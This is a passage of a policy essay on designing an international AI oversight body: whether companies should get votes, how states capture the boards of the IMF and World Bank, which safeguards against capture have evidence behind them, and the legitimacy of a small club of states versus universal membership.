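One argument for giving companies seats is that developers know what their models can do, how long a test takes and which safeguards would fail, and they would have to carry out most of the rules. *From TCP/IP to MCP* by Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) describes a case in which governments wrote technical standards without enough help from the people who build the technology. In the 1980s, European governments and large vendors backed a set of network standards called OSI, which national delegations negotiated before anyone had a working version. Meanwhile, engineers were testing and improving the protocols that now run the internet. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were organizing their work by email over the internet, the network OSI was meant to replace.

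That is a good reason to listen to developers but a weak one for giving them votes. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains those protocols, has no company members and takes no formal votes. An organization can also get information from companies without giving them seats. The operators of nuclear plants have no seats on the IAEA's Board, but the IAEA Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" covered by an agreement, and it forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets. An AI treaty could require disclosure in the same way.

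The case against company votes is that the companies would be judging themselves. They would help decide how strict a test should be, whether one of them had failed it and whether a rival had to stop a training run. Suppose an AI body copied the ILO's 56 seats and required two-thirds to adopt a rule. The 14 company members would need only five other votes to block it, some of which could come from the governments that host them. On a board like Gavi's, two company members would need eight allies to block a rule, which is much less dangerous. Most of the leading developers are American, so company seats would also strengthen the United States.

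Companies already run part of AI governance on their own. The Agentic AI Foundation oversees the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. According to Bucknall and colleagues, eight top-tier member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each appoint one member of its governing board, and the next tier of paying members shares one seat. The charter limits the top tier to eight companies. For the first three years, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block can each veto changes to the charter, including an increase in that limit. The community has no way to remove the leaders.

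In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software passed certain commands to a computer's operating system without checking them. Anthropic, which created the protocol, replied that this was not a flaw in MCP and that application developers should add their own safeguards. Anthropic may have been right, since the suggested fix would have broken many existing tools, but outsiders who disagreed had no independent body to appeal to. Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse any company of abusing its position.

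At the IETF, a committee of ten volunteers, drawn at random from regular participants, appoints the leaders, mostly for two years. Twenty participants can petition for a recall, and a second randomly drawn committee can then remove a leader by a three-quarters vote. These rules have not kept companies out, because a company can pay employees to take part full-time as individuals. The most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 percent of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Taking away companies' votes would therefore reduce their influence but not end it.

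| | Full votes | Observer status | Advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies can do | Pass or block decisions | Speak and see documents | Give advice when asked |
| Main benefit | They share responsibility for the rules | The Board can question them directly | Independent experts can sit beside them |
| Main danger | They judge themselves | They learn of inspections and rivals' secrets | The Board ignores them |
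| Most useful safeguard | A small share of votes and a ban on voting in their own cases | Closed sessions on breaches | A duty to consult and reply in public |

Observer status can work, but states given it instead of a vote tend to resent it. In 1962 the IAEA's Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without voting, after the Assembly had repeatedly failed to elect an African candidate. Some members called this "second-class membership". The objection matters less for companies because they have a weaker claim to equality than sovereign states.

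Advisory committees are easy to ignore. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes two that failed inside companies. Google closed its outside AI council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board resigned when the company announced armed drones for schools without consulting them first. Those boards were outsiders advising a company, but a committee of companies advising governments would have the same weakness. The treaty could require the Board to wait for the committee's comments before adopting a rule, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days so that the committee could not hold up the rule by failing to respond.

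For an AI body, the best combination is probably an advisory committee on rules and observer status at meetings where the Board discusses those rules. When the Board considers a breach or an urgent pause, the accused company should be able to present its evidence and answer questions, but it should then leave, and its competitors should not attend any of the meeting.

Civil society groups have a better claim to a few votes because they would not be ruling on their own conduct. Choosing their representatives is harder, though, because most groups that campaign on AI, unlike unions and employers' federations, have no members to count. A committee drawn by lot from qualified organizations, as at the IETF, could choose the representatives, so that governments could not choose groups friendly to them. The founders could also reserve a seat for organizations that use AI but do not sell it, such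 as hospitals and schools. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees widely used software for running online services, has a separate technical board for users that excludes companies selling the software.

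## How boards decide in practice, and how states and companies capture them

The Boards of the IMF and the World Bank hardly ever vote. Directors discuss a proposal, the chair announces that they agree, and the minutes record a consensus. Vote weights still shape the outcome, because the chair adds them up silently while the directors speak. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) cites the IMF's Rule C-10, under which the chair should ordinarily "ascertain the sense of the meeting in lieu of a formal vote." In practice, the sense of the meeting is the position backed by directors with enough votes to win a formal count.

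This informality allows capture, in which a state or company steers an organization toward its own ends and against the organization's stated purpose.

### From staff draft to consensus

World Bank staff begin a loan by working out a project with the borrowing government and assessing its costs, risks and likely benefits. Managers then decide whether to send it to the Board. Directors can reject a project that reaches them, but they don't vote on projects that staff dropped earlier. A government that can influence which projects reach the Board may therefore not need to win a vote there.

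Large shareholders have the best chance of influencing a decision while it is being drafted. The IMF's managing director heads the staff and chairs the Board. According to Martinez-Diaz, the managing director has significant control over the agenda and lobbies directors in private. The political scientist Randall Stone argues that IMF staff keep the American director's office well informed and tell the other directors less. The secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since a borrower that knew how far the IMF would give way would hold out for exactly that. But it also means that the American government can object while the draft is still easy to change, when other governments know less about it.

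The chair of the IMF's board has a good deal of discretion in meetings. If directors with 52 percent of the votes favor a proposal, the chair can declare it approved or postpone it and look for wider agreement. In 2007, eight of the 24 directors, representing about a fifth of the IMF's members, together had enough votes for an ordinary decision. The chair also oversees the "summing up", which records the board's position, and so largely decides how much of a minority's view is included.

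Formal votes are rare partly because everyone can work out the result beforehand. A director who is going to lose gains little from forcing a vote, but may get a paragraph changed in return for not objecting. Large shareholders also benefit from avoiding a vote, because they can get their way without visibly outvoting a hundred countries.

IMF Board discussions reflect national interests. Malis and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis of directors' comments in 3,111 discussions of developing countries between 1995 and 2015. Comments by the American, German, Japanese, French and British directors correlated with their countries' trade and aid interests.

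Even so, the United States often loses on ordinary loans. From January 1977 to April 1978, it voted against 10 of more than 500 loans at the international lenders and abstained on 17, and all 27 passed. Between 1992 and 1996, its directors at the development banks opposed more than 100 projects on environmental grounds, and nearly all passed. American law requires the directors to withhold support from some kinds of project, so part of this opposition was routine. These counts also leave out any loans that staff never proposed because they expected American opposition.

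### Who picks the head

Except for acting heads, every managing director of the IMF has been European and every president of the World Bank has been an American citizen. Europe and the United States have supported each other's candidates since the 1940s, although neither institution's founding treaty requires this. The EU, Britain and the United States together have about 46 percent of the IMF's votes, and Japan's 6 percent would give them a majority. Candidates from elsewhere now compete openly, but Mexico's Agustín Carstens lost at the IMF in 2011 and Nigeria's Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala lost at the World Bank in 2012.

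Martinez-Diaz called the IMF's process for selecting its managing director opaque and said that the G7 and other European shareholders ultimately settled the choice by negotiation. He also found no performance standards for the managing director and no formal review. The Board could hardly conduct a fair review, because the managing director helps shape its decisions and the directors would partly be judging themselves.

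In an AI body, a similar custom might give the top post to an American and the second to a Chinese official, or the other way round. The founders could prevent that by barring citizens of states that host frontier developers from either post. They could also keep the head of the Secretariat from chairing the Board, so that the person who proposes a measure does not also decide whether the directors have agreed to it.

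### Should directors live at headquarters?

The US Treasury won its argument with Keynes for full-time directors in Washington, but the question has never been fully settled. Martinez-Diaz argues that no single board can do everything governments want from it. Directors who check every staff decision against their national interest protect their governments well but have less freedom to plan for the organization as a whole.

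Resident boards also cost more. In 2006, the IMF's Board met about three times a week and used 6 percent of the administrative budget. The European Investment Bank, which lends mainly within the EU, has a non-resident board that met ten times a year and used less than 1.5 percent. But nationality rules determine who sits on the nine-member committee that runs the bank from day to day, so political pressure from member governments probably reaches further into its management than it does at the IMF.

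The Bretton Woods Committee wants to give the IMF's ministerial committee voting rules and the power to make decisions, according to GlobalMarkets' *A new ministerial council could unlock IMF paralysis, experts argue*. The ministerial committee can currently only advise. John Lipsky, a former acting managing director of the IMF, said that individual members "can cause problems" because it has no voting rules. William Dudley, who chairs the Bretton Woods Committee, conceded that the plan would not replace reform of the vote shares.

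An AI body needs some of its directors, but not all 25, available at all hours, because decisions about a training run can't be left until a quarterly meeting. A duty panel of perhaps seven could live at headquarters and handle urgent measures, while senior officials flew in every month or two to adopt rules and question the body's head. Panel seats would have to rotate quickly, or the largest members would end up holding them permanently.

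### Loans for votes at the Security Council

Researchers have tried for decades to measure how much powerful states influence lending. In an early study of developing countries from 1985 to 1994, Thacker found that a country moving politically toward the United States was more likely to get an IMF loan. Already being politically close to the United States made no significant difference.

Studies of this kind are hard to interpret because political friendship and loans can have a common cause. A government that believes in open markets may sign agreements with the United States and also accept the IMF's conditions more readily. A country with large debts may matter to American banks and also need rescuing.

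Temporary seats on the UN Security Council help separate the effect of political influence on IMF lending from that of economic need. Ten countries hold these seats for two years each, and who gets one depends largely on regional turn-taking and term limits, which have little to do with economic need. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) compared countries on and off the Council, using 7,146 yearly observations of 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries took part in IMF programs in 28 percent of the years when they were off the Council and 34 percent of the years when they were on it. After allowing for fixed differences between countries, the gap was 4.2 percentage points. Among low- and middle-income countries, the unadjusted gap was more than ten points. Participation was no higher than usual in the years just before and after a term.

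Council members also faced fewer loan conditions, but they did not receive larger loans. That is a reason to be cautious about the paper's best anecdote, that Zimbabwe borrowed 38 million SDR in 1981 and 300 million in 1983, when it was on the Council. An IMF spokesman dismissed such cases as "anecdotal and circumstantial."

The statistical evidence is much better than the anecdotes, though it has gaps. Only about 1,200 of the 7,146 observations have data for the full set of economic controls. In a check meant to rule out reverse causation, which used the predictors of Council membership, the effect lost significance once all the controls were included. The data also don't show who acted first, since a government with a new seat might simply ask for a loan more confidently.

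Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Development aid and international politics*, found a similar pattern at the World Bank. In data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, Council members received more projects, but again not larger loans.

*Buying Votes and International Organizations* (2018), by Dreher, Lang and colleagues, examines how Council members actually voted from 1960 to 2015. Allies that voted with the United States received more American aid, while less closely aligned countries that did so received IMF loans. Countries that voted against it received neither. This makes an exchange of votes for money more plausible than the earlier studies did, although a change in a government's outlook might still explain both its vote and its loan. The paper suggests that the United States uses the IMF for rewards it would rather not give openly.

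### Faster payments for friends

Influence can also affect the timing of payments on a loan the Board has already approved. *Do domestic politics shape US influence in the World Bank* reports Kersting and Kilby's finding that the World Bank paid out loans faster before elections in countries whose leaders were friendly to the United States. The effect came largely from years when the US president's party did not control Congress.

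The finding is more convincing than a plain correlation between friendship and speed because the faster payments came mainly when Washington was divided. A president who cannot get foreign aid through Congress has an obvious reason to look for money elsewhere. A friendly government might get faster payments without any American pressure by speeding up its own projects before an election, but it is hard to see why it would do so mainly at those times. The pattern does not clearly extend to the IMF. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland looked for it in IMF lending to Council members, and it did not hold once they added control variables.

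### The 70 percent figure

The broadest recent study is by Druschke and Nievas of the Paris School of Economics (World Inequality Lab, March 2026). They counted the cooperation agreements that each developing country had signed with G7 members in the previous five years, on anything from research to student exchanges, and classed the top quarter of countries as aligned. Between 2010 and 2023, these countries received about 70 percent of the money from the World Bank's main lending arm (IBRD) and 67 percent of the IMF's. For the UN, they measured alignment with the Security Council's five permanent members instead.

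The last column of the table comes from a separate statistical model of the whole period since the 1940s. The model compares countries that have a military alliance with one of these powers to countries of similar GDP and population that have no such alliance.

| | Share of funds going to aligned countries, 2010–2023 | Their share of developing countries' population | Extra funding for military allies |
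|---|---|---|---|
| IBRD | 70% | 52% | 80% |
| IMF | 67% | 6% | 177% |
| IDA, the fund for the poorest | 51% | 37% | No clear effect |
| UN | 20% | 26% | No clear effect |

The 6 percent in the IMF's row is misleading. It appears to count only the aligned countries that borrowed, but compares them with all developing countries, including the many that did not. Any group of IMF borrowers would look small in that comparison. A few huge loans, such as Argentina's, can also change the IMF's percentage a lot.

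Druschke and Nievas describe their results as systematic patterns rather than proof of cause. When they compared each country only with its own past, the effect of alliances was no longer statistically clear for either the IBRD or the IMF. The effect of cooperation agreements remained, but it then also appeared at the UN, which weakens the contrast between the UN and the lenders.

Their best test of causation uses elections. If lenders favor friendly governments, a country should receive less after voters remove one. They tracked lending for five years before and after changes of government. IBRD lending to countries that lost a friendly government fell by about 36 percent relative to countries that lost a less friendly one, but only because lending to the second group rose while lending to the first stayed roughly level. A simpler before-and-after comparison showed a relative fall of about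 a third, and in that version lending to the first group did decline. Neither version found a clear effect at the IMF.

Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, doubt that the United States steers the IMF as much as most researchers believe. Many earlier studies measured a country's closeness to the United States by how often the two voted together in the UN General Assembly. Across IMF loans from 1981 to 2017, the correlation between voting distance from the United States and loan size was only −0.07, a weak tendency for more distant countries to get smaller loans. When closeness was measured by shared treaties and shared memberships in international organizations instead, some results reversed, and countries further from the United States were more likely to get a program. A country's average closeness to the five largest shareholders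 often predicted lending as well as its closeness to the United States did.

A raw correlation near zero doesn't prove much, since it ignores how badly each country needed the money. The point about the five shareholders is harder to answer, because the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain usually want similar things. In a study that looks only at American interests, the whole group's influence can therefore look like Washington's alone.

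These studies make it very likely that powerful states steer some lending. The best evidence comes from the Security Council studies, which show an effect of a few percentage points on the chance of getting a loan. The much larger alignment figures probably reflect both favoritism and ordinary economic ties, and nobody has yet separated the two.

### Stone's account of control in reserve

Stone argues that these results are mixed because organizations such as the IMF have two sets of rules. In normal times, the formal rules apply, and weaker states get a real share in decisions. When something urgent is at stake, the leading state "may intervene and assume temporary control." The other states accept this because it is rare and they want the leading state to stay. The leading state accepts formal rules that give it less influence than its power would allow because it knows it can override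 them.

Bending the rules for a friendly country in crisis may benefit the leading state a great deal today, but every such case makes other members trust the organization less, so the leading state should save its interventions for the cases it cares about most. If Stone is right, averages over thousands of loans will show only a weak effect, even if the United States nearly always prevails in those cases. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that a case the United States lost was not important enough.

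A leading state that can arrange a rescue by itself can threaten to bypass the IMF, and Stone thinks this gives it leverage. But Copelovitch and Powers think this option weakens the leading state inside the IMF, because other members worry less that the United States will act alone than that it will ask the IMF to pay before trying to arrange a rescue itself.

Stone's bargain would be much more dangerous for an AI body than for the IMF. The IMF can make an exception for a favored borrower and still treat the other forty properly. An AI body would exist largely to handle emergencies, which is when a leading state would be most tempted to take over. If the United States or China accepted inspections for ten years and then blocked the one pause that mattered, its earlier compliance would have achieved very little.

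### What influence does to the staff

Malis and colleagues examine how a powerful state affects the advice that a Board receives. In their mathematical model, staff study projects and recommend some to the members. The staff care only about getting projects approved, and they lose time and reputation when a recommendation fails. One powerful state holds a share α of the votes, which is less than half. In the main version of the model, this state cares only about a project's political value. The other members also want the project to do some good.

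If the powerful state holds a share α of the votes, a project it supports needs (1 − 2α)/(2 − 2α) of the other members' votes for a majority, and a project it opposes needs 1/(2 − 2α).

| Powerful state's share of votes | Needed from the others if it is in favor | Needed if it is against |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5%, as at the IMF | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 29% | 71% |
| 40% | 17% | 83% |

Staff can therefore recommend a fairly weak project if the powerful state likes it, but a project the state dislikes must be very good. Nobody has to threaten them, because they anticipate the vote and adjust their advice, which the paper calls "shading".

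Expertise reduces the shading. When staff can reliably tell good projects from bad ones, the other members follow their recommendations and the powerful state's votes matter less. But with too much expertise, the powerful state gets so little from the organization that it may leave, and with too little, the other members have no reason to stay. In the model, the organization therefore works only when expertise is somewhere in between. The model also implies that the other members may gain by letting the powerful state have a fairly large vote, because staff put forward more projects when they expect approval.

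The paper offers this as one explanation for recent American withdrawals from international bodies, but doesn't test it against rival explanations. The result also depends on strong assumptions, including that members cannot trade votes across projects and that staff reveal everything they know about any project they recommend.

Staff at an AI body would mostly recommend restrictions, so they would shade their advice by not recommending them. Inspectors who expected the Board to reject a pause on an American AI system might describe their findings as "inconclusive" and ask for another month. The Board would never vote, so outsiders would not know that anything had happened. But the risk that skilled inspectors would drive the leading states away may be smaller than in the model, because the United States and China would each value reliable information about the other's laboratories, which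 a biased Secretariat could not provide.

### Four ways to put pressure on an AI body

Money is the most familiar means of capture. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, notes that the World Health Organization (WHO) gets more than 75 percent of its budget from voluntary contributions, which donors can withdraw at any time. Some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare a coronavirus emergency because it feared losing China's money. But China was a minor voluntary donor then, and the WHO needed China's permission to send experts to Wuhan, so access may have mattered more than money.

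Curl estimates that an AI organization that enforces standards would cost between $50 million and $500 million a year. A single technology company could easily afford that and might offer to pay it.

Lending staff is a second way for states and companies to capture an oversight body. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and international organizations pay far less. An AI body would be tempted to borrow experts from companies or governments that kept paying them. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on inspectors on loan from governments. In January 1999, American officials told reporters that the United States had used the commission as cover for spying on Iraq. The commission's work in Iraq had already stopped by then, and it never resumed.

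The body would also need computing power to test models. If its inspectors rented capacity from a cloud company that also develops models, or from a data center in a state under investigation, the owner could monitor their tests, delay them or cut off access. A dedicated facility would help, but the host government could still turn off the power, so two sites in states without frontier developers would be safer than one.

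Companies get the most leverage from controlling access to their models. A developer can decide which version inspectors see, how long they have, and whether they may examine its internal workings or only type in questions. It can also offer generous access on condition that the results stay private. Governments can gain similar leverage through the information they share. Some of the IAEA's questions to Iran about undeclared sites came from documents Israel took from Tehran in 2018. The documents were useful, but an agency that relies on one state's intelligence will tend to investigate that state's enemies.

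### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

**Assessed dues** bill each member a fixed amount, which removes the donor's power to choose which work to support. Druschke and Nievas found no clear link between alliances and funding at the UN, which offers some support for this approach. But research cited by Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found that a country's development aid from the UN rose by 7 percent when it joined the Security Council, so the UN is not immune to political influence. Members can also refuse to pay. To limit the damage, an AI body could cap each member's share, as the UN does at 22 percent of its regular budget, and keep a reserve large enough to cover a year without its largest contributor.

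Curl's test is whether an organization could perform its core functions if every voluntary contribution disappeared. For gifts it accepts, he endorses rules that require several donors for each project and cap each donor's share. He also suggests charging companies for audits. Forty-five developers paying $200,000 each would raise about $9 million, less than a fifth of his lowest cost estimate for an organization that enforces standards. The companies should pay through a compulsory levy, whether or not inspectors visit them, so that staff have no reason to please the companies they audit.

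A head or inspector who hopes to be reappointed has a reason to please whoever can block it. The United States blocked a WTO judge's reappointment in 2016, for example. A single nonrenewable term of six or seven years would remove that reason, but not the incentive to please a possible future employer. This proposal is based on cases like the WTO one and general reasoning about incentives, as no study here measures its effect on capture.

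**Published votes.** Citizens cannot hold a government responsible for a vote they never hear about. But open voting also lets a vote buyer check that countries voted as agreed. Security Council votes are public, and the research on vote buying suggests that only countries that voted as agreed were rewarded. Hiding votes only from the public would not help, because the buyer usually has a director at the meeting. Publishing the inspectors' draft recommendation alongside the final one, with the reasons for every change, would be more useful. This would expose pressure applied between the two versions, when most of it probably occurs, but it would not reveal a recommendation that staff never wrote down.

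**Independent evaluation.** The IMF's evaluation office published Martinez-Diaz's blunt criticism of the IMF's own Board, which shows that an internal critic can speak freely. At the World Bank, however, Kilby and Michaelowa found that evaluators gave better project ratings to countries with temporary Security Council seats. The later working paper on domestic politics found this only in years of divided government in Washington. An AI body's evaluators should report to the Assembly, have their own budget and retest a random sample of models, including some that the inspectors had cleared.

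**Recusal.** A state whose company is under investigation should not vote on the case. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes, but members have rarely done so. The EU does better because it doesn't count a government's vote when ministers decide whether that government has broken the budget rules.

When votes are weighted and a member is recused, the threshold should apply only to the votes of members who may take part. Suppose a pause needs 60 percent of all votes and the United States, with 26.3 percent under the earlier illustrative formula, has to step aside. If its votes still count in the total, the pause needs 81 percent of the remaining votes (60 of 73.7), and recusal has the same effect as an American vote against it.

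**Staff hiring rules.** After the Iraq scandal, the Security Council replaced the commission in December 1999 with a new one whose inspectors were UN employees. This is a single case, but it is close to what an AI body would do. The Secretariat should pay all its inspectors itself, at close to industry salaries if necessary, and forbid them to hold shares in AI companies. A ban of perhaps two years on working for a developer they have inspected would also help, though it would put off some of the best candidates.

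**Fixed formulas** leave the Board less to decide, and they have somewhat better statistical support than any of these. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries divides most of its money by a formula that combines population, income and a rating of each government's performance. Druschke and Nievas found no clear link between alliances and the fund's lending, although the same governments sit on the Board of the bank's main lending arm, where allies received more money. The two arms serve different countries, so the formula may not be the whole explanation, and bank staff still produce the ratings. An AI body could apply the same principle by publishing its tests in advance and making a pause automatic when a model exceeds a set score. A state that wanted an exception would have to ask for it openly and win a vote.

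## Legitimacy and the risk of rival organizations

An AI oversight body that no state or company had captured could still fail if governments refused to obey it. Its legitimacy raises the questions of whether people and governments accept its authority and whether they should. Researchers can study the first question by running surveys and tracking who complies, but the second requires a moral argument. The answers can differ, because citizens may trust an organization that misleads them, and a government may reject a fair ruling because it lost.

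### A right to rule

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, treats legitimacy as a moral question and defines it as the right to rule. A legitimate institution is justified in making rules and trying to get others to follow them, and those others have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. An institution does not have to be fully just to be legitimate. If governments obeyed only perfectly just institutions, they would have none to obey and would lose the benefits of coordination.

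Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as the standard for legitimacy because many governments do not represent their own people, and weak states often consent because staying out would harm them too much. They also reject global democracy, in which every person has an equal say, because nobody currently knows how to build it. Their own standard combines the continuing consent of democratic states with several other conditions. The last column of the table applies each condition to an AI body run only by the states that develop frontier models.

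| Condition | What it requires | A body run by the frontier states |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Democratic states go on agreeing to it | Doubtful, since most democracies would be outside |
| Minimal moral acceptability | It does not persistently violate basic human rights | Likely to pass |
| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get | Its strongest point, if it really restrains its members |
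| Institutional integrity | Its conduct broadly matches its stated goals and procedures | Fails if members restrain rivals and spare their own companies |
| Openness to scrutiny | Outsiders can learn enough to judge it and to challenge its goals | Its weakest point, because members would want secrecy |

Because the condition on benefits is comparative, a club of two or three states might be legitimate while nothing better is possible, but lose that legitimacy once a broader body could do the job without unreasonable expense or disruption. The condition on scrutiny allows the club to keep some things secret, such as the date of an inspection or the details of a model. But if it also keeps the reasons for its decisions secret, nobody outside can tell whether it is honoring its commitments.

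The club's legitimacy also depends on whom it rules. If the United States and China limited only their own developers, they would need little permission from India. They would need much more if they told India not to train a large model, or stopped selling it chips to keep it from doing so.

### Fair procedures and good results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between input legitimacy, which an institution earns by giving the people it affects a fair say, and output legitimacy, which it earns by solving their problems. Most later writers use this distinction. A small club is weak on input legitimacy and tries to make up for it by solving problems, while a universal body is weak on output legitimacy and relies on its broad membership.

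An international AI body would find it unusually difficult to defend its legitimacy by pointing to results, because its successes would be hard to see. If it stopped a training run and nothing bad happened, its supporters would believe it had prevented a disaster, the company would call the order a false alarm, and no one could determine who was right. By contrast, a government that borrows from the IMF can see the money it receives. Since outsiders could rarely check the AI body's results, they would have to judge it mostly by how it made decisions. A club of frontier states would therefore have more reason to care about procedure than its members may think.

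Even a fair procedure has to produce results, though. An assembly that hears all 193 states but reaches agreement two years after a dangerous model is released has failed the people it consulted.

### The case for a small club

Only a few governments have to act for an AI oversight body to work, because the United States and China have nearly all the frontier computing power. Two governments can meet quickly, and they might show each other evidence about their laboratories that neither would show to 190 delegations. Above all, these two must accept the restraint, because other states can outvote them but cannot inspect their data centers without permission. Nighat Dad, a digital rights advocate quoted in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, says "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

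The Partial Test Ban Treaty shows how quickly a small club of states can reach agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it in Moscow in ten days in July 1963, and it took effect that October. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three then invited all other states to join the treaty on the terms they had already settled, and most did. But France and China, which were still developing their nuclear weapons, refused. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

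### The case for universal membership

Those refusals illustrate the practical argument for including every state, since a state has no duty to follow rules it never accepted. AI developers could move to such a state more easily than a nuclear test site could, and the state would have a strong incentive to advertise its lack of inspectors.

The moral argument for broad representation is that everyone bears the risk. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, people in Ghana will be at risk even though they had no part in building the model. Many democratic theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them, and few decisions would affect more people than whether to permit a dangerous training run.

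Defenders of a club reply that people who bear a risk are owed protection, which a seat in a slow organization may not provide. Airline passengers, for example, do not vote on engine maintenance. But passengers can choose not to fly, and their own governments decide which airlines may land, whereas nobody can opt out of a pandemic. The comparison therefore supports leaving technical judgments to experts more than it supports leaving them to the airline.

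Advocates of universal membership also argue that it need not slow urgent decisions, because all states can belong to the Assembly while a small Board takes those decisions, as at the IAEA. This is convincing for a body that already exists, but founding one is much slower. Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982, and it took effect only in 1994. The UN's present work on AI is also slow. It has a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue, whose first meeting in July 2026 drew delegations from 163 countries. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both, told Stokel-Walker that the next chance to review their powers will come in 2027 or 2028.

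A club can also grow. In 1987, two dozen countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its rules restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. China and India still held back until 1990, when the richer members agreed to help poorer ones pay for substitutes through a fund run by a committee with equal numbers from developed and developing countries. Both then joined, and eventually so did every other UN member.

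This is the best precedent for starting small, but the founders had to give outsiders money and half the seats on the body that spent it. If a group of frontier states offered the rest of the world only a finished text to sign, it would repeat the approach of the test ban, and the states trying to catch up would again be the most likely to refuse.

### What people say they want

Surveys offer some evidence on why people accept international organizations, though their results conflict. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2015), in *The Social Legitimacy of International Organisations*, used two large international surveys to study public confidence in the UN. They found that confidence correlated with the UN's performance and with people's general trust in political institutions, while how well the UN represented people's interests explained little of the variation in confidence.

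*Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a different result from an experiment in four countries. Some respondents read about an international organization with more democratic or fairer procedures, and others read about one with better results. Both kinds of information changed how legitimate respondents thought the organization was.

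The two findings may be compatible. Few people know how the UN makes decisions, so its procedures can hardly affect their opinion of it. But they do respond when an interviewer describes those procedures. If so, the public would start to care about an AI body's voting rules when a controversial decision put the rules in the news. The experiment also found that a wider range of qualities mattered for economic organizations than for those dealing with security or climate. An AI body that ordered emergency pauses would look more like a security organization, so people might judge it on fewer qualities.

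National interest also shapes people's idea of a fair rule. Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022), in *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations*, asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between hypothetical versions of the UN that differed in nine ways. Respondents widely favored keeping or increasing the UN's authority, and liked bodies that would represent citizens more directly. But their choices depended partly on whether their own country would gain or lose influence, so a single formula may not seem fair everywhere.

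In *Elite Attitudes and the Future of Global Governance*, Scholte, Verhaegen and Tallberg (2021) surveyed 860 people in leading positions in government, business, the media, research and civil society, and found that they had moderate confidence in international organizations. A companion study compared such people with ordinary citizens in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States, and found that the citizens generally had less confidence. Diplomats who are content with a voting rule may therefore misjudge how the public at home will receive it.

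In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, about three-quarters wanted international laws on AI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 machine learning researchers, who had high trust in international and scientific organizations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries. Both surveys suggest that an AI body would start with some goodwill. Neither included a question on whether votes should be weighted or equal, and people can easily approve of international rules while imagining that their own country will write them.

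### Two banks that dissatisfied states built

Governments can express dissatisfaction more forcefully by founding an organization of their own. While the US Congress was holding up the IMF's 2010 reform, emerging economies set up two development banks. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed on the New Development Bank in July 2014. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States and Japan did not join.

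| | AIIB | New Development Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Source of votes | Mostly capital; 12% basic votes and a small bonus for founders | Capital, in equal amounts from the five founders |
| Largest share | China, 26.4% | 20% for each founder at the start |
| Most serious decisions | Three-quarters of votes and two-thirds of members | Two-thirds of votes and four of the five founders |
| Who can block these alone | China | No one |
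| Protection for the founding group | Asian and Pacific members normally hold at least 75% of capital | Founders keep at least 55% of votes; no other member may exceed 7% |
| Head | A citizen of an Asian or Pacific member; both so far Chinese | The post rotates among the founders |

The AIIB changed who was in charge but kept most of the old system. Votes still depend mostly on shareholdings, the largest shareholder, China, has a veto over amendments, and the president has so far always been a Chinese citizen. The AIIB differs from the IMF in that its proportion of basic votes is twice as high and its directors do not live at headquarters. Chinese officials said at the start that new members would dilute China's share, but the bank now has more than 100 members and China still has its veto.

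The New Development Bank made a bigger change. No founder can block a serious decision alone, although any two can. But the bank also ties votes to money, and its founders have equal votes because each subscribed $10 billion. This equality limits the bank's size. China, whose economy was more than 25 times as large as South Africa's in 2014, could easily have subscribed more, and it subscribed almost $30 billion at the AIIB. Later members also get less generous terms than the founders, who kept a guaranteed majority.

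Neither bank has cut its ties to the older system. The AIIB's founding agreement, *亚洲基础设施投资银行协定*, lists cooperation with existing development banks among its purposes, and the World Bank helped finance many of the AIIB's early projects. Both banks suspended new lending to Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, although Russia was a founder of each. They sell bonds to international investors, who might have stopped buying if the lending had continued. The five founders of the New Development Bank also agreed on a $100 billion emergency fund that resembles the IMF, but a member can draw only 30 percent of its limit unless it also has an IMF program. This supports Lipscy's argument that competing with the IMF is very hard.

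A change of rules also did not settle whether outsiders would accept the AIIB. In June 2023 its Canadian head of communications resigned and said that Chinese Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank rejected this claim, but Canada froze dealings with it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

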